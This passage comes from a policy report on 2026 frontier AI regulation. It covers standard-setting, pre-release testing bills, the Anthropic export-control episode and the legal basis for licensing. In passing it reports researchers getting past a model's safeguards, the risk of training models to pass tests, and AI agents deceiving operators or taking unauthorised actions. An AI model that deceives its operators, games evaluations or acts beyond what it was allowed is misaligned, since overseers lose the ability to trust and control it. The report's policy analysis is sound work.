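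Other states are at an earlier stage. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes these organisations, reports that Virginia ordered a study of them in April and that Connecticut then became the first state to authorise a pilot programme. Neither state has yet produced evidence that privately written standards make AI safer.

### Principles first, rules later

The choice of drafter also depends on how detailed a standard needs to be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a rule that limits drivers to 70 miles per hour with a principle that tells them to drive at a reasonable speed. The rule is easier to follow and enforce, but a bad rule can burden people without making anyone safer.

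They suggest first asking how detailed a requirement can sensibly be. This depends on how well people understand the risk, whether they know how to reduce it, how much certainty companies need, and whether companies' interests match the public's. They then suggest deciding who should fill in the details, based on each body's expertise, incentives and speed, and on whether anyone can oversee it.

The answers to these questions vary across nine safety practices. Governments could already write specific rules about what developers must report, because they know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Requirements for testing dangerous capabilities should stay broad for now, because the methods change quickly and a developer's own staff usually know best how to draw out what their model can do.

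Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend starting with principles, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would turn more of these principles into rules as good practice emerged. Meanwhile, regulators and independent assessors would watch closely how companies complied, and governments would urgently hire experts. Schuett and colleagues also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

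The argument relies on regulators being better at judging a company's safety measures than at designing them. This is plausible, just as a restaurant inspector can spot a dirty kitchen without being able to run one, but the inspector knows what a clean kitchen looks like. If an agency told Tamarack only to keep risk "acceptable", Tamarack could call one extra biological attack in 100 years acceptable, and the agency would have trouble defending a refusal in court. Broad principles work better for a regulator that supervises a company over several years than for one that has to approve or reject a particular model.

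Schuett and colleagues also list the assumptions behind their advice and say that a regime with more rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Regulation can also move the other way, from detailed rules towards principles, as US nuclear regulation did from the 1990s after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident.

### Europe's two attempts

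The European Union has tried both drafting by consensus and drafting by appointed experts under its AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and relies on European standards bodies for the technical details. If a company follows one of the resulting harmonised standards, regulators presume it has met the legal requirements that standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

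In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing many of these rules, to as late as December 2027, partly because the voluntary standards were not ready.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half the members of the committee drafting the standards worked for companies or consultancies.

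For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead. Work began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. Participants could comment but could not vote. Thirteen independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text, publishing three drafts before the final version. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late but three weeks before the legal duties took effect.

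The code took a little over nine months to draft, while the standards bodies had not finished after more than two years. The experts drafting the code could decide disputed points themselves, whereas a standards committee has to keep negotiating until its members agree. Comparing the two on speed somewhat favors the code, because the code leaves developers to define how much risk is acceptable, which is one of the hardest parts of setting a standard.

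The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the largest developers had privileged access. Developers attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had much more limited ways to contribute. The Commission had good reason to consult developers closely, because they knew which tests were feasible, but it could have published their requests. Privileged access evidently did not give every company what it wanted, since Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

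### Should the government set the standards?

In August 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks. Developers would have a say in the standards, but the regulator would write them, drawing on companies' practices, independent research and technical analysis from CAISI.

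The standards would cover hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. For each risk, Tamarack would have to describe its tests, explain why they were sufficient, and state what result would make it act. The regulator would judge whether the answers met the federal minimum and would update that minimum on a fixed schedule. Private verifiers might later help check compliance, but ARI would not let them make rules or judge whether a framework was adequate.

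On 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders asking for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory standards. The letter, which five individuals also signed, cites whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents involving AI agents as evidence that voluntary commitments are not enough.

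The best argument for this position is that developers have a financial stake in how strict the standards are. A strict limit could cost Tamarack months of sales, while people outside the company would bear most of the harm from a lax one. Tamarack's staff may know more than any official about how to test the model, but this does not entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept.

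The best argument against having officials draft the standards is that they may turn a bad test into law. Schuett and colleagues thought in 2024 that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lacked the expertise to set detailed capability thresholds. CDT wrote in September 2026 that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that people still disagree about the key risks. A test written into law could stay there for years after developers learned to train their models to pass it.

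ARI's plan partly avoids this by letting developers propose their own tests. But it would also bar the standards from ever allowing a lower margin of safety than before. This rule would stop companies from lobbying for weaker limits at each review, but it could make a mistaken standard hard to remove. The regulator would have to show that the replacement was at least as safe, and the results of two different tests may not be comparable.

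Capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulators, could still happen if government drafted the standards. Hadfield and Clark list several routes, including campaign donations, shared professional networks and officials' dependence on companies for information. They also cite research that found industry groups sent 60 to 65 per cent of the responses to discussion papers and drafts from the private board that sets US accounting standards.

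Most of this evidence shows who took part but not whose views prevailed, so it does not show how much industry influence weakened the standards. The clearest examples of weakening come from companies that wrote their own standards, such as xAI. A regulator that wanted to drop a threshold would at least have to propose the change publicly and give reasons that a court could review.

The case for government drafting is therefore strongest for the limits themselves, such as how much uplift is too much. Circular A-119 similarly says that standards for methods of measurement, if they are mainly empirical, usually need less scrutiny than standards that involve less objective judgments. The agency could set Tamarack's 5-point limit through formal rulemaking and let CAISI, academics and developers propose ways to run the trial.

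The agency could not leave the methods entirely to them, though. A model that fails when tested with its refusals switched off could pass under the same limit with its refusals switched on. The agency would need to approve each method and have a quicker procedure than full rulemaking for replacing one that had stopped working. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory to recruit the government's examiners. The agency would need similar powers to recruit people who could spot a flawed method before Tamarack's engineers learned to exploit it.

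## What officials may do with the results

Suppose CAISI tests Tamarack's model and finds that it gives untrained people a lot of help with a biological weapon. Tamarack disputes the finding and still wants to release the model on Monday. Under some proposals, officials could only report the finding, while under others they could delay or forbid the release.

Licensing is at the strict end of this scale. Most proposals from US lawmakers and companies in 2025 and 2026 would give officials less power than licensing would, even when they make testing compulsory.

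### Compulsory tests without a veto

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces much of it with comments on each provision. Khan works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Under the blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. It would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes.

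CAISI's job would not be "to approve or block deployments". Tamarack would have to publish the findings and its response to them, and could then release the model anyway. If CAISI missed a deadline set in the law, Tamarack could release the model without penalty.

Bad publicity might still restrain Tamarack. So might the prospect of paying for any severe harm, since the blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability. Khan thinks this combination is workable for most of the framework but weakest for catastrophes, because damages paid after an attack do not undo it. A published warning might put off some of Tamarack's customers, but a would-be attacker could also learn from it which model to use.

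OpenAI changed its position twice between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, Altman and the company were both open to licensing. In May 2025, Altman rejected government vetting before release. The 2026 blueprint brought back a compulsory test but left the decision with the developer, as did the limits Altman and Brockman proposed that November.

One explanation is that OpenAI had far more revenue to lose from a refusal in 2026 than in 2023. Another is doubt about the government's abilities, since the blueprint calls for CAISI to build expertise before taking on new duties. But the blueprint also argues that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI, which is hard to reconcile with letting a lab ignore a test's result.

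Anthropic took the opposite side eight days later. According to Khan, it proposed a testing regime modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), from July, is closer to OpenAI's approach. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model, including the weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA could offer security guidance, but King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the developer would not need approval or have to fix anything. The developer could release the model once the 21 days had passed, even if the NSA was still testing it.

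The bill covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board would decide which capabilities count, so a developer might not know at first whether the law applied to it. A developer that withheld its model would have seven days after a warning to withdraw it from sale and give the NSA access. After that it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, a minimum that is less than 1 per cent of daily revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion a year.

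In September Warner tried to pass a different bill, which would have created an AI Safety Board and provided 45 days of access before release. He asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, and Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The longer period would have helped testers, since an uplift trial with hundreds of volunteers would hardly fit into 21 days.

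### Suspending a model after release

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model but would not require models to be approved first.

The duties depend on the developer's size. Any developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework and hire an outsider each year to check that it complies. Only a very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must hire a private assessor to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The assessor needs a licence from the Commerce Department, but the developer does not.

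If Tamarack had spent $4 billion, its framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, but no licensed assessor would have to judge whether Tamarack had made its model safe enough. Even a very large developer could release several models between assessments, because the assessor has to report only every six months unless something important changes.

Under the assessor's standard, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much looser than a fixed limit on risk. Tamarack's hypothetical risk assessment put the remaining risk at 100 expected deaths a year. If officials valued a life at $13 million, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those deaths would count as a cost of $1.3 billion a year. Tamarack could pass by showing that its model was worth more than that to its customers.

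If the assessor recommends improvements, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them. The bill sets no fine for a poor answer, though Commerce might be able to require some corrections through regulations. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A company that disobeys could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

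These are strong powers, but the deadlines favour the developer:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days.
2. Tamarack has ten days to ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The burden of proof is on the Secretary.
4. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, but only while the provisional order is still in force. Each renewal needs a new finding.

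If Tamarack asks for a hearing on day 10, the decision is due by day 40, which leaves five days to issue the final order before the provisional order lapses. If the decision comes a week late, the provisional order will already have lapsed. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts are materially different, so Tamarack can go back to selling the model.

The order is also limited to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Commerce may raise that threshold but not lower it. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations, so the Secretary could not have used this power against them directly.

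Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before the public gets a model, whether to block it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, concludes that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events. One advantage of the bill over a licence is that officials would not need to review every harmless model. But the bill works only if the danger becomes clear before the harm occurs, and a suspension cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

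### Testing before release, with or without a refusal

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licence in 2023, but their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would instead set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would cover models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Developers could release such a model only if they took part and handed over what the department asked for, which could include code, training data and weights. Those who broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day.

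The bill does not specify what happens after a bad result. The department must give the developer a formal report, but nothing requires the developer to act on it. The department's power over a release therefore depends on what "participate" means. If enrolling and answering every request is enough, Tamarack could release a model that failed every test. If Tamarack must also complete the tests, the department could hold the model back indefinitely, because the bill sets no deadline for them. A court might have to choose between the first reading, which gives the department no veto, and the second, which creates something close to a licence.

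The senators may have left this open because they wanted evidence first. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements. MIRI, a non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) but regrets that developers would not have to disclose anything before training a model or using it internally. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

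That month, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that might have gone further. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the bill would have let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court, but they had not settled how far this power would go. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

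Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the negotiations on Thune's bill. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes her own principles, published on 7 October. Under them, government and private testers would test frontier models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met federal standards. A committee aide suggested that national security experts could test whether models can help with weapons, while private testers might be better at checking whether AI agents deceive their operators. Cantwell left enforcement for later, so it is not clear whether a failed test would stop a release.

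Sexton, writing for the centre-left think tank Third Way, is much clearer. An evaluator would decide whether each frontier model was safe to release, and any that failed would stay off the market. Sexton argues that the White House can already block models through export controls and executive orders, without a predictable process, so a law would limit an existing veto.

The evaluator could be CAISI or a licensed private assessor. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but the White House might pressure it. A private assessor would be less exposed to political pressure, but the developer would pay it. Sexton wants any refusal to be temporary and reversible where possible, but does not propose a time limit for the evaluation.

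| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Time allowed | Effect of a bad result | Effect of a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blueprint | The most capable models | CAISI | A period set by law | Developer publishes it and may release | Developer may release |
| Warner's S. 5061 | Models strong at dangerous tasks | NSA | 21 days before release | Voluntary guidance | Developer may release |
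| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10^26 operations; assessors only for the largest developers | Licensed private assessors | A report every six months | Suspension if catastrophe is imminent | Suspension lapses |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | No limit | A report to the developer | No deadline to miss |
| Senate draft | AI developers | Commerce Department auditors | Unsettled | Possible block, open to challenge in court | Unsettled |
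| Cantwell's principles | Frontier models | Government and private testers | Continuous | Undecided | No deadline to miss |
| Third Way | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | CAISI or private assessors | No figure | No release | Not addressed |

### When the evaluator runs out of time

Under the proposals that cover missed agency deadlines, the outcome favors the developer. For a busy agency, this rule could matter more than the power to refuse a license.

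Suppose developers submit 30 models a year and CAISI can evaluate 20. If silence counts as approval, ten models a year are released without an evaluation by CAISI. If it counts as refusal, the queue grows by ten models a year, so after two years it holds 20 and a new applicant has to wait a year.

Each rule also changes how developers and officials behave. If silence means approval, Tamarack has a reason to submit its model in a busy month and answer CAISI's questions slowly. If silence means refusal, officials have less reason to hurry, because the public will blame them for a disaster but may never notice a useful model that arrived late. A long queue would also put pressure on officials to approve models quickly, which could leave the tests as shallow as before.

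Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for more data, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to wait for the FDA's approval. CAISI could use Kelsey's tactic only if the law let it pause the review period when a developer's answers were incomplete.

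Waiting for approval also has drawbacks. Sexton cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had begun using it. If approval delayed a frontier model by even a few months, a rival's newer model could overtake it.

Khan objects that OpenAI's rule would make the check weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. A developer could release a model because the evaluator was too busy, when precaution would normally mean waiting. Khan suggests either funding CAISI well enough to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

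CAISI's budget is $15 million, according to Sexton, who wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks that even at that level, the hardest things to pay for would be scarce experts, whom AI companies pay far more, and secure computers for classified work. She also questions the plan to build up an industry of private assessors, because with only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to do the assessments itself, sooner and with more independence.

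An extension alone would only postpone the problem if the queue kept growing. A better rule might combine an extension with a limited release. If CAISI missed its deadline, Tamarack could offer the model to a small group of vetted customers while testing continued. Sexton already wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first. If CAISI still hadn't decided, the model could eventually be approved by default if it was much like one that had already passed, but not if early results showed a dangerous new ability. This rule would be more complicated to run, but it would reserve the longest delays for the models most likely to justify them.

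Under OpenAI's blueprint, the duty to undergo an evaluation would begin only when CAISI is ready, and the blueprint sets no date for that. It would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws first, they would be gone before the federal tests existed. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had completed a set number of evaluations.

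### The part left for NIST

None of the published texts makes following the AI RMF a condition of releasing a model. Cantwell comes closest to basing a regime on NIST's work, since she would have NIST set the safety standards that testers and auditors apply. Those standards could draw on the framework, but they would also have to set limits, which the framework does not do.

Warner would greatly change the role of NIST, which does not regulate anyone, by giving it new jobs rather than new uses for its guidance. NIST would house a public register of frontier models and the board that decides which capabilities count as dangerous. If a developer released a model without giving the NSA access, NIST's director would report it to the Attorney General.

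CAISI is part of NIST, so OpenAI's blueprint also relies on NIST's staff. But under the blueprint, CAISI's director would report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another senior official, which could separate the testers further from the people who maintain the framework.

The FRONTIER Act mentions neither NIST nor CAISI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that CAISI would have licensed the private assessors under an earlier draft. The July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. It would also require developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate widely accepted national and international practices. Tamarack could cite the AI RMF in that explanation but would still choose its own thresholds.

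### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Cantwell, the lawmaker most interested in NIST standards, is now likely to chair the Commerce Committee, the main Senate committee for AI. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed will expire in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

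The president remains the main obstacle to new AI rules. Trump said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Rozen took as an indication that he would not sign new ones. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which requires many Republican votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch law.

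A compulsory test that lets the developer decide whether to release the model probably has the best chance of becoming law, because OpenAI has already endorsed one and companies would lose little power. A law that lets officials refuse a release looks unlikely before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him.

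## The legal power to refuse a release

No US statute lets officials refuse a licence for an AI model. But in June 2026, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its next one.

### What the administration did in 2026

Some officials had likened their plans for overseeing AI to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump rejected that model in an executive order signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of hacking skills. Under section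 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

This disclaimer stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not affect their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer.

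Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that no foreign national anywhere could access either model without an export licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

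Researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

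The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days.

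Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July. OpenAI released the model two days later.

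In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. The September accord then added a promise of independent assessment but no means of enforcing it.

### Is it voluntary?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to a licensing system, in which the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI may have agreed to the limited preview voluntarily, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best products.

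The Center worries most that secret rules make favouritism easy. In its hypothetical examples, a president gives his own party early access to a model before an election, or holds back one company's model while approving a rival's. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

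The administration describes the framework as voluntary, and the text of its order supports that. Its account of the Anthropic case also suggests that it was responding to one problem rather than planning to approve every model. According to InfoQ (2026), David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, wrote that officials hoped Anthropic would fix the flaw and that Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible".

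Each side is right about one of the companies. Anthropic literally needed a licence, because for 18 days it could not legally serve foreign customers without permission. OpenAI received a request that it could have refused, though at large risk.

But neither company could look up the standard it had to meet. Anthropic spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, and still lost the model three days after releasing it. Tamarack could study both cases closely and still not know how to avoid the same treatment.

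### What a lawful refusal would need

Anthropic does not object to refusals in principle. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The June order lacked most of what such a process would need:

| Requirement | The June order | What a licensing law could provide |
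|---|---|---|
| Authority from Congress | A 2018 export control act, applied in a new way | An express power to refuse training or release |
| Published criteria | None | Limits set by regulation, such as 5 percentage points of uplift |
| Reasons | No details of the security concern | A written decision, with secret evidence shown to the developer in confidence |
| Time limit | "Until further notice" | A fixed period, renewable only on new evidence |
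| Appeal | Mostly within Commerce, because the act exempts its decisions from the usual court review | A prompt hearing, then a federal court |

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order either and that no interagency review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

Secrecy is normal for this kind of letter. Commerce regularly tells chip companies in private that they need a licence to supply a particular Chinese customer, which affects few people. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The order took away a product with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom had no way to find out why.

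### Authority from Congress

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), the fullest study of how developers might challenge a licence in court, concludes that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models. Mark and Scher want to restrict dangerous models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it hard to find that power in an old law. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Licensing AI would almost certainly qualify, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A judge would therefore decide independently whether a foreigner who types a question into a website has received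 an "export".

Commerce might well lose that argument. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to let Commerce control remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but his order covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown accepts, though, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis.

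Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

Export control law would be a strange basis for a licence, even if the courts upheld its use, because a developer that could verify its customers' citizenship could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans.

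President Biden used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to make developers report on their models. Mark and Scher point out that the Act's purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. It might let the government demand information, but they think it would probably not support a ban on releasing a model.

The most serious objection to licensing by presidential order is the lack of legal authority, which Congress could supply by statute. Congress would have to state plainly that the agency may refuse to let a company train or release a model, and which kinds of danger justify refusal, but it would not have to list every test. If Congress only told the agency to promote "safe AI", a court could easily decide that it had not meant to create a licence.

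### Free speech and the burden of proof

In the 1990s, the US government required an export licence for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, argued that the requirement violated his right to free speech. The courts agreed that the program's source code was a way for people to communicate ideas. But the appeals court did not extend free-speech protection to object code, the version that only a machine reads. The ruling is not binding today, and Mark and Scher say the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

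They think a model's weights are more like object code, because engineers discuss training methods with each other but nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. A law against releasing weights would therefore be easier to defend than a law against publishing the method that produced them. Tamarack's paid service would be easier to regulate than a university group that published its code, weights and findings together, because the group's work looks more like Bernstein's.

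A model's answers are harder to classify. The model probably has no right to free speech, but people who use it to write do, and the Supreme Court has also protected the right to receive information. However, courts have often upheld limits on what software does, including restrictions on computer files for making untraceable guns.

If a court decided that a release was protected speech, a licence would be a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. The government can rarely justify banning speech outright in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it failed to stop newspapers from printing secret documents about the Vietnam War because it could not show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Licensing schemes face a test that is easier to meet. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and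 a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

The burden of proof could change the outcome for Tamarack, whose hypothetical trial on biological weapons was too small to show whether uplift was above or below the limit. Tamarack fails if it has to show that its model is under the limit, but it can release the model if the agency has to show that it is over. Putting the burden on the agency would still stop models that were clearly over the limit, but it would do much less about uncertain dangers, which are a large part of the case for licensing.

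The agency would also need to decide promptly. If it treated its own silence as a refusal and had no deadline, its refusals would be easy to challenge in court.

These safeguards may not apply if the rules are content-neutral, meaning they do not depend on what the speech is about. Testing whether a model can break into a server mostly concerns conduct, but testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen concerns the content of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary.

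Mark and Scher think it could succeed. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Biological weapons fit that precedent fairly well. Loss of control over an AI system may be too abstract for some judges, although the unauthorised actions that developers reported in 2026 give the government better evidence than it had when Mark and Scher wrote.

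A free speech challenge would therefore be serious, but it would probably not defeat a licence limited to dangerous capabilities. The challenge would be much stronger if officials also used the licence to influence the political opinions a model expresses. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could make such demands in secret, which is another reason to publish the criteria.

### Hearings and delays

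The Constitution also requires due process before the government takes away someone's property. This usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A company that already holds a licence has a stronger claim than one applying for the first time. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might have been at fault.

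If Tamarack's model were already on sale, the agency would normally have to give the company a hearing before revoking its licence. In an emergency, it could act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as cities may do when they seize rotten food. A sudden order like the one Anthropic received could be lawful on that basis, but the agency should still give its reasons and hold a hearing within days.

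Mark and Scher also warn that a licence with no end date, like the certificate in *Certified Safe*, gives its holder an indefinite entitlement. They suggest that licences lapse unless renewed.

A company could also claim that officials had singled it out. Some people suspected this in Anthropic's case, because the company had been fighting the Pentagon since February over being designated a "supply chain risk". Such claims rarely succeed, because the company has to show that the government had no rational basis for treating it differently. The agency could best protect itself by running the same tests on every developer's models and keeping the results. If Anthropic is right that several rival models could find the same flaws that Fable can, the agency would have needed to explain why it restricted only Fable.

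These requirements should be manageable, because a well-run agency would want to give reasons and hear objections anyway. Delays in rulemaking are a bigger practical problem. The White House can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together these steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Approval for a new standard form can also take most of a year. Mark and Scher give a maximum of 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268.

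One proposal would have Congress exempt AI licensing from both White House review and public comment. This seems too broad, because the comment period is when outsiders can object that a limit is too strict or too lax. Congress could keep both steps for the limits and exempt only changes to the test methods, which are likely to need updating far more often.

### Private assessors

Congress can't simply give a private body the power to refuse a release. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set working hours and wages for their competitors. A law that required every developer to follow whatever standards the Frontier Model Forum adopted would have a similar flaw, since the Forum's members compete with the companies the law would bind.

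Private bodies can still do much of the work if a government agency keeps control. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions. The agency may also have to review a private body's decision before it takes effect. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the government had reviewed the decision.

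The draft licence condition on biological weapons could fail for this reason. It would bar Tamarack from deploying its model until an outside assessor confirmed the trial result. If the assessor refused, a private firm would have blocked the release without any official making a decision. To fix this, the assessor should report to the agency, and the agency should make the decision, even if it nearly always follows the assessor's advice.

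### Commerce, Energy or a new agency

Congress would also have to choose who makes that decision. Smith compares three homes for a licensing body and finds no perfect fit.

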